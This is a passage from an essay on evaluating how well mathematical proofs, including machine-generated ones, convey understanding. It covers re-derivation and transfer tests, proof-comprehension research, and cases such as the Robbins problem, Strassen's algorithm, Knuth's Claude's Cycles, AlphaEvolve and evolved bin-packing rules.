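A decisive idea can also have a low count. A new method may not be used again for years, and a test set can include only problems that somebody has already thought of. Some ideas can't be stated as lemmas. The advice to look for a quantity that every move preserves applies to both the domino problem and the 15-puzzle, but it isn't a theorem, so Lean can't check it. A solver who learned this strategy from the domino problem and used it to settle the 15-puzzle would be recorded as reusing nothing, and even the score for adapted reuse would be low because the two proofs have so little text in common.

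## Human re-derivation

A re-derivation test checks whether a reader can rebuild a solution after putting it away. A reader who has learned the solution's strategy should be able to do this even without taking any lemmas from it, though a reuse count would then stay at zero. The test fits the theories of understanding better than any score computed from the text. Avigad counts the ability to discover a proof as part of understanding it, and Hamami and Morris require the reader to have reconstructed its plan.

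### The protocol

Each reader studies one version of the solution for a fixed time, say an hour, and then hands in the solution and any notes. About a week later, the reader gets the theorem statement and blank paper, and has another hour to prove it. The delay gives readers time to forget the wording. If the solution is a Lean proof, readers should be able to use Lean and its automation while rebuilding it, since the test isn't meant to measure how well they remember command names.

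Before anyone reads anything, the evaluator writes the solution out as a tree of intentions, in Hamami and Morris's sense, and uses it to mark three things separately:

1. The plan score is the share of the tree's upper branches that appear in the reader's attempt.
2. The key-choice score covers decisions that a competent reader wouldn't make automatically, such as which auxiliary number to define. Part of the mark is for making the choice and part is for giving a reason for it.
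3. The detail score covers the remaining calculations and checks.

Take the theorem that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4. Suppose there were only finitely many, 3, p₂, …, pₙ, and let

M = 4p₂p₃…pₙ + 3.

None of the listed primes divides M, and M is odd, so all its prime factors leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Their product must then also leave remainder 1, but M leaves remainder 3, a contradiction. The plan is to build a number that must have a new prime factor of the right kind. The key choice is M, in particular leaving 3 out of the product, because otherwise 3 would divide M and there would be no contradiction. The remainder and divisibility checks are details.

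A reader who rebuilds this proof but includes 3 in the product has recovered the plan but missed part of the key choice. Another reader might reproduce every remainder calculation but be unable to say what M is for. Adding the three scores could give these two readers the same total.

### The chessboard under the protocol

The table shows how the three proofs about the 8 by 8 chessboard would probably fare with an hour for rebuilding.

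| Version | Plan | Key choices | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case tree | Try every placement; easy to remember | The order of the scan, though many orders would do | Far too many branches to rebuild |
| Symmetric tree | The same, with half the search dropped | The reflection that swaps the missing corners | Still far too many branches |
| Colouring argument | Find something that every domino keeps in balance | Two alternating colours | 32 squares against 30, in a minute or two |

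Readers of the case tree would get full marks for the plan, but comparing them with people who saw only the theorem corrects for this. Those people would also think of trying every placement, so the text gets no credit for it. Many of them would also know the colouring argument, because it is famous, so an evaluator would have to ask about it beforehand and exclude anyone who knew it.

A re-derivation test also needs a solution too large for readers to regenerate by brute force in the time allowed. On the 4 by 4 board, a reader who remembers only "try every placement" can redo the search in a few minutes and would score well on the details without having remembered any of them.

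### How much a reader has to store

The mathematician Timothy Gowers supplied much of the theory behind this test in his essay "Mathematics, Memory and Mental Arithmetic", which considers how much a reader must remember to reconstruct a proof. In a 2018 blog post quoted in Learning Subwiki's *Memorization in mathematics*, Gowers says the limits of short-term memory are a large part of why people find some mathematical statements interesting and not others.

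Gowers's quantity concerns what a reader must still remember after reading a proof, whereas the pebble counts of Lindsay and colleagues estimate what the reader has to keep in mind while following it. Gowers's quantity is close to the one Wilkenfeld's account requires, which is the length of the shortest note from which a given reader can rebuild the solution.

An evaluator could measure the storage requirement by letting readers keep a note of at most k words, with a different k for each group. The requirement is the smallest k at which half of a group can rebuild the solution. For the theorem about primes, a number theorist probably needs no note, while a first-year student might need "M = 4 × product + 3, leave out 3". The requirement therefore depends on both the text and the kind of reader, and a successful cleanup lowers it for readers of the same kind.

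The time limit is essential here too, because without it a reader could in principle settle every board from the three-word note "Try every placement". Kolmogorov complexity had the same problem with the case tree. Limiting the reader's working time solves it just as limiting computation does.

### Steps that seem to come from nowhere

Readers have to memorise more of a proof when it contains steps they couldn't have thought of. George Pólya discussed such proofs in a 1949 article, "With, or without, motivation?". According to Morris's *Motivated Proofs*, Pólya suggested that readers want to see that each step is correct and how it advances the argument.

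His example was an inequality due to Torsten Carleman. If a₁, a₂, … are nonnegative numbers, not all zero, with a finite sum, then

Σ (a₁a₂…aₙ)^(1/n) < e Σ aₙ.

A short proof begins by defining numbers c₁, c₂, … so that c₁c₂…cₙ = (n + 1)ⁿ for every n. Each later line is easy to check, but for most of the proof the reader has no idea why anyone would define these numbers.

The numbers cₙ come from a failed first attempt, which directly applies the fact that a geometric mean is at most the arithmetic mean. This bounds the left side by a sum in which a₁ has the coefficient 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The two means are close only when the numbers being averaged are nearly equal, so it makes sense to first multiply the terms by weights that even them out. In the hard case aₙ shrinks roughly like 1/n, so the weights cₙ grow roughly in proportion to n. A reader who knows this can remember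 to weight the terms before averaging and then look for suitable weights, instead of memorising the formula for the c's.

Rebecca Morris, who co-wrote the account of understanding as plan reconstruction, adds a third demand to Pólya's two, that readers can recognise where the steps come from. *Motivated Proofs* (2019) defines a proof as motivated if and only if mathematicians can identify the task each step is meant to perform and where the step could reasonably have come from. The key-choice score should include a mark for the reason, because a reader who can say where a choice came from has some chance of making it again after forgetting it.

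*Towards a database of motivated proofs* (Gowers, 2026) describes a project to collect proofs that make clear where each idea comes from. Gowers observes that much of the literature introduces definitions and lemmas well before their usefulness becomes clear. He thinks this is a problem for people learning to do research and for AI systems trained on the same texts. Re-derivation tests need a well-motivated human proof to compare with the cleaned-up machine proof, and such a database could supply it.

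### Strassen's seven multiplications

It can remain unclear where a step came from long after everyone has accepted the result. The textbook method for multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices uses eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that uses seven. Applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, it reduces the number of operations needed to multiply n by n matrices from about n³ to about n^2.81. Anyone can verify Strassen's seven products by expanding them, but the formulas don't show why these particular sums and differences work.

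Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore published a derivation in 2017 that a reader can remember. (Other people had derived the method before them in other ways.) Take three unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ pointing from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. They add up to zero, and the sum of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ is 3/2 times the identity matrix I. For 2 by 2 matrices A and B, define

aᵢⱼ = wᵢᵀA(wⱼ − wᵢ) and bⱼₖ = wⱼᵀB(wₖ − wⱼ).

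Then, writing tr for the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix,

AB = tr(A) tr(B) I + (8/27) Σ aᵢⱼ bⱼₖ (wᵢ − wₖ)wₖᵀ,

where the sum runs over the six orderings (i, j, k) of 1, 2 and 3. Each term needs one multiplication of a number computed from A by a number computed from B. There are six of these, and the product of the traces makes seven.

The identity follows from summing over all 27 combinations of i, j and k. If two indices are equal, one of the three differences is zero and the term vanishes, which leaves the six orderings. Multiplying out the differences in the full sum gives eight sums. Six of them vanish because the vectors add up to zero, and the other two are 27/8 times AB and −27/8 times tr(A) tr(B) I.

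The new derivation uses more machinery than Strassen's version, but the reader has less to remember. A reader can rebuild it from a note such as "triangle vectors; subtract so that repeated indices vanish". Rebuilding Strassen's version from memory means recalling seven products of sums with the right signs, or searching for them again.

The two methods are also equivalent up to a change of coordinates, as Hans de Groote proved in 1978 for all ways of multiplying 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications. Comparing the finished algorithms would therefore miss most of what Grochow and Moore added. A person who read only the 1969 formulas and came back a week later with the triangle argument would get an excellent re-derivation score, even though they would have supplied almost all of the explanation themselves.

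### Tests of proof comprehension

Researchers in mathematics education have spent years developing tests of whether a student understands a proof. *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejía-Ramos, Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes seven aspects of comprehension and illustrates them with the theorem about primes that leave remainder 3. The questions below show what each aspect could mean for that proof.

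| Aspect | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | What does it mean that M leaves remainder 3? |
| Justification of claims | Why does p₂ not divide M? |
| Logical structure | Which earlier claims does the contradiction depend on? |
| Higher-level ideas | Which of these summaries describes the proof best? |
| General method | Could the method handle primes that leave remainder 2 on division by 3? |
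| Application to examples | If 3, 7 and 11 were the only such primes, what would M be? (311) |
| Modular structure | Why does the proof need the fact about products of numbers with remainder 1? |

The top three rows are about individual lines and the links between them, so they roughly match the detail score. The questions about summaries and modules are closer to the plan.

Mejía-Ramos and colleagues also mention two abilities that mathematicians had described to them but that the education literature hadn't discussed: recognising where a proof stops being routine, and recognising why the obvious approach fails. Both would be good additions to the key-choice score. In the example about primes, a reader might explain why the same argument doesn't work for primes that leave remainder 1. It fails because a number with remainder 1 needn't have a prime factor with remainder 1. It can be a product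 of two primes with remainder 3, such as 21 = 3 × 7.

Writing good questions takes time, and an evaluator would have to repeat much of the work for every machine solution. The grant summary on Grantome describes a project to build validated tests for three proofs from a course that introduces students to proof. The researchers began with open-ended questions based on the seven aspects, interviewed a small sample of mathematics students about their answers, and used the interviews to write later versions. The finished tests are short and multiple-choice, and between 152 and 201 students took each one.

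Multiple-choice questions can also reveal the plan by listing it among the answers. *Comparative Judgment and Proof* (Davies, 2020) avoids this by asking for a written summary of a proof. Judges compare pairs of summaries and choose the better one, and their combined choices give each summary a score without a marking scheme. Judges valued summaries that identified the method and the key objects in the proof, which is close to scoring the plan and the key choices. Davies reports strong evidence that the task is reliable and valid.

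However, students wrote these summaries with the proof in front of them, as is common in comprehension tests. The task therefore measures whether readers can find the plan in a text, which is necessary for rebuilding the solution later but may not be sufficient. Giving the summary task at the end of the study period and the re-derivation task a week later could distinguish readers who never found the plan from those who found it but later forgot it.

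### The same text with better readers

The best evidence on how much comprehension depends on the reader comes from experiments that kept the text fixed. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) taught students to explain each line of a proof to themselves, using earlier lines or things they already knew. The training took about 20 minutes and didn't cover the proofs used in the tests.

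In the first experiment, 76 mathematics undergraduates read the proof about primes. Half had received the training, and the other half had read a passage on the history of right-angled triangles. All then commented on the proof line by line and took a 14-question test, with two questions for each of the seven aspects. The trained students scored 18.2 out of 28 on average, compared with 14.2 for the others, a difference of almost one standard deviation. They also gave about twice as many real explanations in their comments (11.5 compared with 5.8).

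The second experiment used an eye tracker, with usable data from 28 students. Trained students scored 7.56 out of 10, compared with 5.56 for the other students. They also looked at each point for longer, 301 milliseconds on average compared with 276, and moved their eyes between lines more often, as one would expect if they were looking for logical connections.

The third experiment took place in ordinary lectures, with 107 first-year students and 15 minutes of training from a booklet. The benefit was smaller, at 0.41 standard deviations. Twenty days later it was 0.35 on a different proof, so the students had kept a better way of reading, though not necessarily the content of the first proof.

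In the first experiment, a short lesson in reading raised scores by four marks out of 28, with the proof unchanged. A cleanup would have to be very good to raise them as much. If the readers of the cleaned-up version were more careful than the readers of the raw version, the difference in scores could easily be mistaken for an effect of the cleanup. Random assignment is the main protection against this. Giving everyone the same training beforehand would also help by reducing the number of readers who fail only because they didn't read closely.

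Hodds and colleagues estimate that around 45 per cent of the variation in scores on their first test reflects knowledge or skills other than proof comprehension. They infer this from the test's internal reliability of 0.73, which measures how consistently the questions rank students. That can't really separate comprehension from general ability, so the true share could be higher or lower.

### The Robbins problem

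One machine proof has gone through several rounds of human reworking, which makes it possible to see what each round added. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, tells the first part of the story. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "or" and "not", written here as + and n. In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three laws are enough to define it. Two of them state that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter, and the third is

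n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Herbert Robbins conjectured soon afterwards that a simpler equation could replace the third law:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Every Boolean algebra satisfies Robbins's equation. The open question was whether every algebra that satisfies it and the other two laws is Boolean. Huntington and Robbins couldn't find a proof, and Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on the problem.

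Steve Winker made the important change of approach in the early 1980s, when he looked for extra conditions that would force a Robbins algebra to be Boolean. One is that some element C absorbs another element D, meaning that C + D = C. A weaker one is that n(C + D) = n(C) for some C and D. Winker proved by hand that each condition is enough, using insight from searches with automated provers. It remained to show that every Robbins algebra contains such a pair.

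On 10 October 1996, EQP, an equational theorem prover that William McCune had developed at Argonne National Laboratory, found the missing part after about eight days of searching. It started from Robbins's equation and the assumption that no C and D satisfy the weaker condition, and derived a contradiction. McCune then used this proof to guide a second prover, Otter, to a more detailed proof that a very simple program could check. The search was not entirely automatic. Mathesis Universalis (1997) quotes McCune describing how he made many runs and adjusted the search parameters after looking at the output.

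McCune himself began the reworking. His *Solution of the Robbins Problem* gives a version that derives the stronger condition, C + D = C, directly. This version doesn't need the lemma about the weaker condition, so a reader has one less step to remember.

Bernd Dahn published a simplified revision of the machine proof in 1998. In *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, Grabowski (2001) drew on it, along with the work of McCune and Huntington, to write a formal version for the proof assistant Mizar. This is some evidence that Dahn's text was complete and clear enough for another person to work from. But Grabowski could consult it throughout, so his success doesn't show how much of the argument someone could rebuild from memory.

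Louis Kauffman changed the notation. Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, sets out to show that people can fill in and understand the computer's proof. In his notation, "not" is an enclosure around an expression, and "or" is simply writing two expressions next to each other. If round brackets stand for the enclosures, Robbins's equation in the form that EQP used,

n(n(n(y) + x) + n(x + y)) = x,

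becomes

(((y)x)(xy)) = x.

This removes four n's and three plus signs. More importantly, the reader can stop thinking about order and grouping, since only what lies inside each enclosure matters. A better notation makes the derivation easier to follow and rebuild, but by itself it doesn't explain why EQP's particular chain of equations leads to an absorbing pair. To confirm that the new notation helps, one would have to give each notation to a different group of readers and compare what they can rebuild.

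A single score for a re-derivation of this proof would be especially misleading. The plan's top-level step is to find an element that absorbs another, an idea Winker had more than a decade before the machine proof. A reader who remembers this step but can't find such a pair of elements has retained the human part of the solution and lost the machine's part. The comparison group should therefore see Winker's lemmas as well as the theorem.

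### How much the reader supplied

The main objection to re-derivation is that a good mathematician might rebuild a solution by inventing their own strategy for it. The test would then measure the reader's skill rather than how well the solution conveys understanding. This problem is more serious with more skilled readers, but for many machine solutions, only skilled readers can attempt the test.

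For some theorems, a group that sees only the statement would almost certainly score zero for a complete proof. For example, able people failed to solve the Robbins problem for 63 years. Any reader who can rebuild such a proof has relied heavily on the text. But the reader may still have supplied the reasons behind the steps, as Grochow and Moore did for Strassen's formulas. The key-choice score is meant to measure those reasons.

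For easier theorems, the evaluator needs the group that sees only the statement, and also the group that studies the raw version, because a strong reader can construct a good plan for a proof that had none. If readers of the raw version do as well as readers of the cleaned-up version, the cleanup might still have helped weaker readers, so the test is worth repeating with a less experienced group.

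Comparing success rates can miss a change in how readers prove the theorem, so the evaluator should also check whether the plan readers rebuild matches the one in the text.

| Group | Rebuilt the text's plan | Used a different plan | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up version | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Raw version | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| Statement only | 5 | 30 | 65 |

Compared with the statement alone, the cleaned-up version raises the success rate by 25 percentage points and the share of readers who use its plan by 45 points. Some readers who could have proved the theorem anyway must therefore have learned a new way to do it. The evaluator shouldn't credit the text for the 10 readers in the top row who succeeded with a different plan.

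This comparison fails when a theorem has only one natural proof, because everyone who succeeds will have the same plan. Arbitrary choices within the proof can then help show where a reader got the plan. In the theorem about primes, the proof above uses M = 4p₂…pₙ + 3, but 4 × 3 × p₂…pₙ − 1 would work just as well. A reader who uses M after studying that proof probably got it from the text, while one who uses the other number probably learned it elsewhere or worked it out. This evidence is not conclusive, since someone could arrive at either number independently.

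Finding enough readers is harder. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d standard deviations with 80 per cent reliability takes about 16/d² readers in each group. Detecting an effect as large as the one in the first self-explanation experiment takes about 18 per group, but detecting one of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 100. An undergraduate proof can attract that many readers, but a proof at the edge of a specialised field may have only a few dozen qualified readers, and many of them will have heard the main idea before any test begins.

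### Memorising the text

The opposite error is to credit understanding to someone who has memorised the solution. Wilkenfeld's fellow student, who memorised a soundness proof word for word, would have done very well on a re-derivation test the next day. This error is most likely with short proofs. Macbeth's two-sentence proof of the triangle inequality takes a minute to memorise, but nobody would memorise a 20,000-token proof.

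A longer delay makes memorisation harder but doesn't rule it out. The separate scores help more, because someone who reproduces every detail, down to the choice of letters, but can't give a reason for any key choice has probably memorised the text. In the previous test, copying an arbitrary choice was also a sign that the reader got the plan from the text. The reader's ability to give reasons distinguishes that case from memorisation.

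Even a request for reasons can fail if the text states them, because a student can memorise them. Mejía-Ramos and colleagues note that students might similarly answer a question about M by matching symbols. They suggest showing students a poor choice of M and asking why the proof would fail. An evaluator could also forbid the original choice and ask the reader to find another M that works. A reader who knows that M must leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 and not be divisible by any prime on the list has a good chance of finding 4 × 3 × p₂…pₙ − 1, but one who remembers only the formula does not.

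## Transfer to related problems

A transfer test changes the theorem rather than a single step of its proof, such as the choice of M. The evaluator chooses a set of related problems (the transfer set) in advance and compares how many of them readers of each version of the solution can solve. Automated provers face a similar test when they try to reuse stored lemmas, but a person can also apply an idea that no lemma states.

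### Designing a transfer set

The evaluator should set the problems, time limits and marking rules before anyone reads the solution, because someone who already knows the solution will tend to pick problems that suit it. The evaluator can guard against this bias by defining a family of problems and drawing from it at random.

The problems should range from near variants, which change only a number or a position, to distant ones, which share only an idea with the original. Solving a distant variant is better evidence that a reader has learned a strategy, but it also depends more on skill that the text didn't supply, so the test needs the same comparison groups as before. The evaluator should report solution rates separately for each distance, because success on many near variants can hide complete failure on the distant ones.

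The set must also include problems where the method should fail. Without them, a reader who applies the method to everything gets full marks. Let h be the share of problems within the method's reach on which readers apply it correctly, and f the share of problems beyond its reach on which they apply it anyway. A simple score is

h − f,

which is zero for someone who always applies the method and zero for someone who never does. Suppose one group has h = 0.8 and f = 0.6, and another has h = 0.6 and f = 0.1. The first group solves more of the problems that the method fits, but scores 0.2 against 0.5, because its readers have little idea when to use it.

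For the colouring argument, a graded set might look like this.

| Distance | Problem | What the reader has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Remove two other squares of the same colour | Only the positions |
| Near | Remove opposite corners of a 10 by 10 board | The count, now 50 against 48 |
| Middle | A piece moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. Can it start in one corner, visit every square once and end in the opposite corner? | Moves replace dominoes |
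| Distant | Fill a 6 by 6 by 6 box with 1 by 2 by 4 bricks | The colouring itself |
| Beyond reach | Remove one square of each colour | A tiling exists |
| Beyond reach | Remove both neighbours of a corner, and two other squares of that corner's colour | No tiling exists, but the colours balance |

The touring piece changes colour on each of its 63 moves, so it ends on the opposite colour from its start. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the tour can't run from one to the other. The box is harder, because colouring its small cubes alternately gives 108 of each colour, which doesn't rule out a packing. The reader has to colour it in alternating blocks of 2 by 2 by 2 instead. This gives 14 blocks of one colour and 13 of the other, or 112 small cubes against 104. Every brick covers four cubes of each colour wherever it lies, so the bricks can't fill the box.

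### The 2,016 ways to remove two squares

An 8 by 8 board has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs of squares, and these give a convenient family of related problems because the right answer is known for every pair.

- The corner case tree settles 2 pairs. It was built for one pair of opposite corners, and its mirror image settles the other.
- The colouring argument settles 992 pairs. Each colour has 32 squares and so 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs, and removing any of them leaves the colours unequal.
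- The remaining 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs have one square of each colour. Here the colours balance, and the colouring argument gives no answer.

Ralph Gomory found a separate argument for these last pairs. It uses a closed loop that visits every square of the full board once, always moving to a neighbouring square. The colours alternate along the loop, so removing one square of each colour leaves one or two stretches, each with an even number of squares. Dominoes laid end to end cover each stretch, so a tiling always exists.

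A reader might conclude from the colouring argument that removing any two squares makes the board impossible to tile. This reader would score 100 per cent on a transfer set drawn only from the 992 same-colour pairs, but about 49 per cent on one drawn from all 2,016 pairs. Another reader might believe that dominoes can tile a board whenever the colours balance. This reader would answer every pair correctly, although the colouring argument doesn't justify the belief. The last problem in the table exposes the mistake, because the isolated corner has no free neighbour, so no domino can cover it. Asking for a proof or a tiling would also expose it.

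These counts are valid only if the reader reuses an argument instead of searching from scratch, so a transfer test needs a time limit for the same reason as a re-derivation test.

A proof by Shmuel Winograd shows how much the count can depend on what the reader adds. With two opposite corners removed, the board's top row has seven squares, so in any tiling an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend from it into the next row. The same is true of each of the seven pairs of neighbouring rows, so the number of vertical dominoes is odd. The number of horizontal dominoes is odd for the same reason, which makes the total even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes.

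As written, this proof covers only the corners. But if the missing squares are r rows and c columns apart, the same reasoning shows that the number of vertical dominoes is odd exactly when r is odd, and the number of horizontal ones is odd exactly when c is odd. For two squares of the same colour, r + c is even, so the total number of dominoes is even and can't be 31. Winograd's proof therefore extends to the same 992 pairs as the colouring argument, but only if the reader works out the role of r and c. An evaluator who counted all 992 pairs would be crediting the text with the reader's work.

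### Why extension should indicate understanding

Mark Steiner based his distinction between explanatory and non-explanatory proofs on something close to a transfer test. In 1978 he proposed that an explanatory proof depends visibly on a property that characterises some object in the theorem. If we replace that object with a related one and keep the idea of the proof, we should see the theorem change in response. He called this deforming the proof.

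The proof that the square root of 2 is irrational illustrates the idea. If the root were a fraction a/b, then a² = 2b². Every prime occurs an even number of times in the factorisation of a square, so the prime 2 would occur an even number of times on the left and an odd number on the right, which is impossible. Replacing 2 with 3 or 5 gives new theorems with no further work. Replacing it with 4 makes the count even on both sides, so there is no contradiction, which is correct because the square root of 4 is a whole number. The reason for measuring both h and f is that the proof extends to some related problems and fails on others where the claim is false.

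James Woodward's theory of causal explanation includes a related idea, that an explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. This is hard to apply to mathematics, because 2 could not have been a perfect square and nobody can say what would follow if it were. The usual solution is to change the object and keep the mathematical facts fixed. "What if the number were 4?" and "What if we removed these two squares instead?" both have definite answers.

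Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu argued in 2005 that Steiner's account cannot accommodate a proof that the mathematician Alfred Pringsheim regarded as explanatory. The proof establishes a test for the convergence of infinite series. If Hafner and Mancosu are right, a proof can explain its theorem without meeting Steiner's criterion, and a low transfer score doesn't prove that a text explains nothing.

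A proof can also be easy to extend without explaining much. Induction proves that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, and the same routine proves the corresponding formulas for squares and cubes, but only after someone has supplied them. A reader who has mastered the routine will do very well on a transfer set that contains only statements to prove. Some of the problems should therefore require readers to find out what is true, like the domino problems where readers aren't told whether a tiling exists.

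The cases below are attempts to extend actual machine solutions. Unlike the controlled teaching studies that measure transfer, they had no comparison groups, but their records are detailed enough to show where much of each extension came from.

### Claude's Cycles

*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks. It concerns points ijk, where each coordinate runs from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, and each arrow increases a different coordinate by 1, with m − 1 wrapping around to 0. The task is to divide all the arrows into three closed tours that each visit all m³ points. Knuth had a solution for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m from 4 to 16. Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, which produced a general rule for odd m after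 31 explorations and about an hour.

The rule is a short program that takes m as input. Stappers ran it for every odd m from 3 to 101, and it worked each time. A reader can run the program with a different odd m without understanding it, so variants that change only this number would be useless in a transfer set.

The program came without a proof, and Knuth supplied one. Write s for the remainder of i + j + k on division by m. In one of the three tours, i changes only when s = 0 and j = m − 1, so the tour must visit every point with i = 0 before i changes. Meanwhile, k increases by 2 modulo m from each point with s = 0 to the next. For m = 5, k takes all five possible values (3, 0, 2, 4, 1) before i changes. For m = 6, it takes only 3, 5 and 1, so the tour misses half of the points with i = 0. Someone who has read the proof can say at once why the rule needs an odd m, which is hard to work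 out from the program alone, even after finding that it fails for m = 6.

Knuth also widened the result by extending each of the 11,502 tours that exist for m = 3 to larger m, treating the coordinate values 0 and m − 1 as the two ends and every value between them as the middle one. Of these tours, 1,012 still worked for m = 5, and 996 worked for both 5 and 7. Those 996 work for every odd m. A transfer set containing only m = 5 would therefore have passed 16 tours that fail at m = 7. Knuth deduced that exactly 760 rules of the same form as Claude's are valid for all odd m. This extension came from human analysis and an exhaustive count, with Claude's rule as the model.

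One of the 760 is simpler than Claude's. *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* presents a rule that uses only s and j, not i. Knuth credits the rule to Maximilian Reitbauer and says he would have found it himself if he had looked carefully through his list.

The rule for odd m did not carry over to even m, a much harder variant, although it had shown that general rules could exist. Claude found separate solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but no pattern, and a second session of about four hours ended with a program that still had to search for each solution. Ho Boon Suan then used GPT-5.3-Codex to generate a more complicated rule for even m from 8 upwards, and GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a proof of it. Keston Aquino-Michaels found a considerably simpler rule by working with GPT and Claude together.

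*Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* (Park, 2026) settles all m ≥ 3 independently of Knuth's note and proves that one method for odd m cannot work for even m. Park starts from the obvious colouring, in which each colour always increases the same coordinate, and repeatedly swaps two colours on suitable sets of points. Five swaps give a solution for every odd m. To show that this fails for even m, Park gives each colour a sign, which is −1 if the colour contains an odd number of closed tours of even length and +1 otherwise. A swap never changes the product of the three signs. When m is even, each colour starts with m² tours of length m, so the product is +1. In a solution, each colour is a single tour of even length m³, so the product is −1, and no sequence of swaps can turn the starting colouring into a solution.

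This argument works the same way as the chessboard colouring, with the product of the signs as the quantity that never changes. It rules out only Park's approach, and Park used a different construction for even m.

*Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (Park, 2026) later extended the result from three coordinates to any number d ≥ 2, again for every m ≥ 3. It uses a new method, which starts with a single ring of m points joined by d parallel sets of arrows and splits the arrows between more coordinates one step at a time. For odd m, each tour still visits every point after a split because a certain total leaves the same remainder as 1, −1, 2 or −2 on division by m, and none of these shares a factor with an odd number. The step of 2 in Knuth's proof works for odd m for the same reason. A reader of Knuth's proof might recognise that reason, but would not have learned the splitting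 method from the proof.

The same work contains good problems for testing whether a reader knows the limits of the result. With three coordinates and m = 2, the arrows can't be divided into three tours. With two coordinates that run through 3 and 4 values, no tour visits every point. With 3 and 6 values, such a tour exists, but the arrows can't be divided into two of them.

### AlphaEvolve's generalisations

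Knuth's problem had a natural parameter, and Claude happened to produce a rule that covered half its values. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluator keeps the best ones, can be told to look for rules that work across many values of a parameter. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes trying the system on 67 problems. In its search mode, each program searches for a good construction of one size, and the programs are hard to interpret. In its generalizer mode, a program has to produce a construction for any size n, and its score depends on how well it does over a range of sizes, so the search includes a test of transfer.

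They used this mode for Kakeya sets. Take all points with d coordinates, where each coordinate is a whole number modulo a prime p. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it small. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found several new constructions. One of them works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 and shows that

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points are enough. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think, a reasoning system, worked out formulas for the sizes of such sets, and in one case AlphaProof, another system, turned the argument into a complete Lean proof.

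The evaluator rewarded success across many primes, and the constructions carried over to other primes. It did not reward success across dimensions, and many of the methods that worked in three dimensions stopped working in four, so AlphaEvolve had to find a new construction. Deep Think's proof for the four-dimensional construction involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so Georgiev and colleagues checked it by hand. The construction matched a published one except on a three-dimensional part of the space, although nobody had explicitly given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper.

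People did the extension for Nikodym sets, in which every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. Georgiev and colleagues replaced them by hand with simpler surfaces and an element of chance, and obtained a better construction for every fixed dimension from three upwards. They describe the machine's version as a good starting point for human intuition. A transfer test on the raw version alone might not have revealed this benefit, since readers would first have had to simplify it.

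Another of their experiments concerned Nikodym sets in two dimensions, for number systems whose size q is the square of a prime. AlphaEvolve first found sets that left out only about q log q of the q² points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without describing one, and it eventually found several. Knowing that something can be done is an advantage, so the statement-only group must be told exactly what the machine solution achieved. Otherwise, the benefit of knowing the result will be mistaken for a benefit of reading the text.

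### Evolved rules for packing bins

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the aim is to fit them into as few fixed-capacity bins as possible, placing each item as soon as it arrives. A standard rule, Best Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved rules that beat Best Fit on items drawn from particular distributions, and its developers said the resulting programs tend to be interpretable.

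Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested five bin-packing rules evolved with language models and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Best Fit, a hand-designed rule, came first overall. The FunSearch rule they call FSW did worst on every dataset. On 5,000 items of the kind it evolved on, FSW exceeds a lower bound on the number of bins by only 0.69 per cent, against 4.14 per cent for Best Fit, but across the benchmark its average excess is 113.21 per cent, against 5.85 per cent for Best Fit. Another FunSearch rule, FS1, came second overall, so evolved rules don't always transfer badly.

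These results concern the programs, but a person who read the programs might still have learned an idea that works elsewhere. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tried to find one in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. FS1 is a list of conditions, including ten lines that never affect the result. It evolved for bins of capacity 150 and items of sizes 20 to 100. If placing an item in some bin would leave at most 7 units free, the rule puts it there. Otherwise it uses a bin that would still have more than 21 units free. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and the only partly filled bin has 75 units free. Best Fit uses that bin and wastes the last 15 units, because no item is small enough to fill them. FS1 opens a new bin and keeps the 75 units for a better match.

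FSW has only a few lines of code, but Herrmann and Pallez could not explain it from the code. Its last scoring step subtracts the previous bin's score in the list from each bin's score. They compared its decisions item by item with those of a simpler rule and found that it behaves roughly as if it had a threshold near 20, a number that appears nowhere in the program. They would have had to use the same method to study a program they couldn't read.

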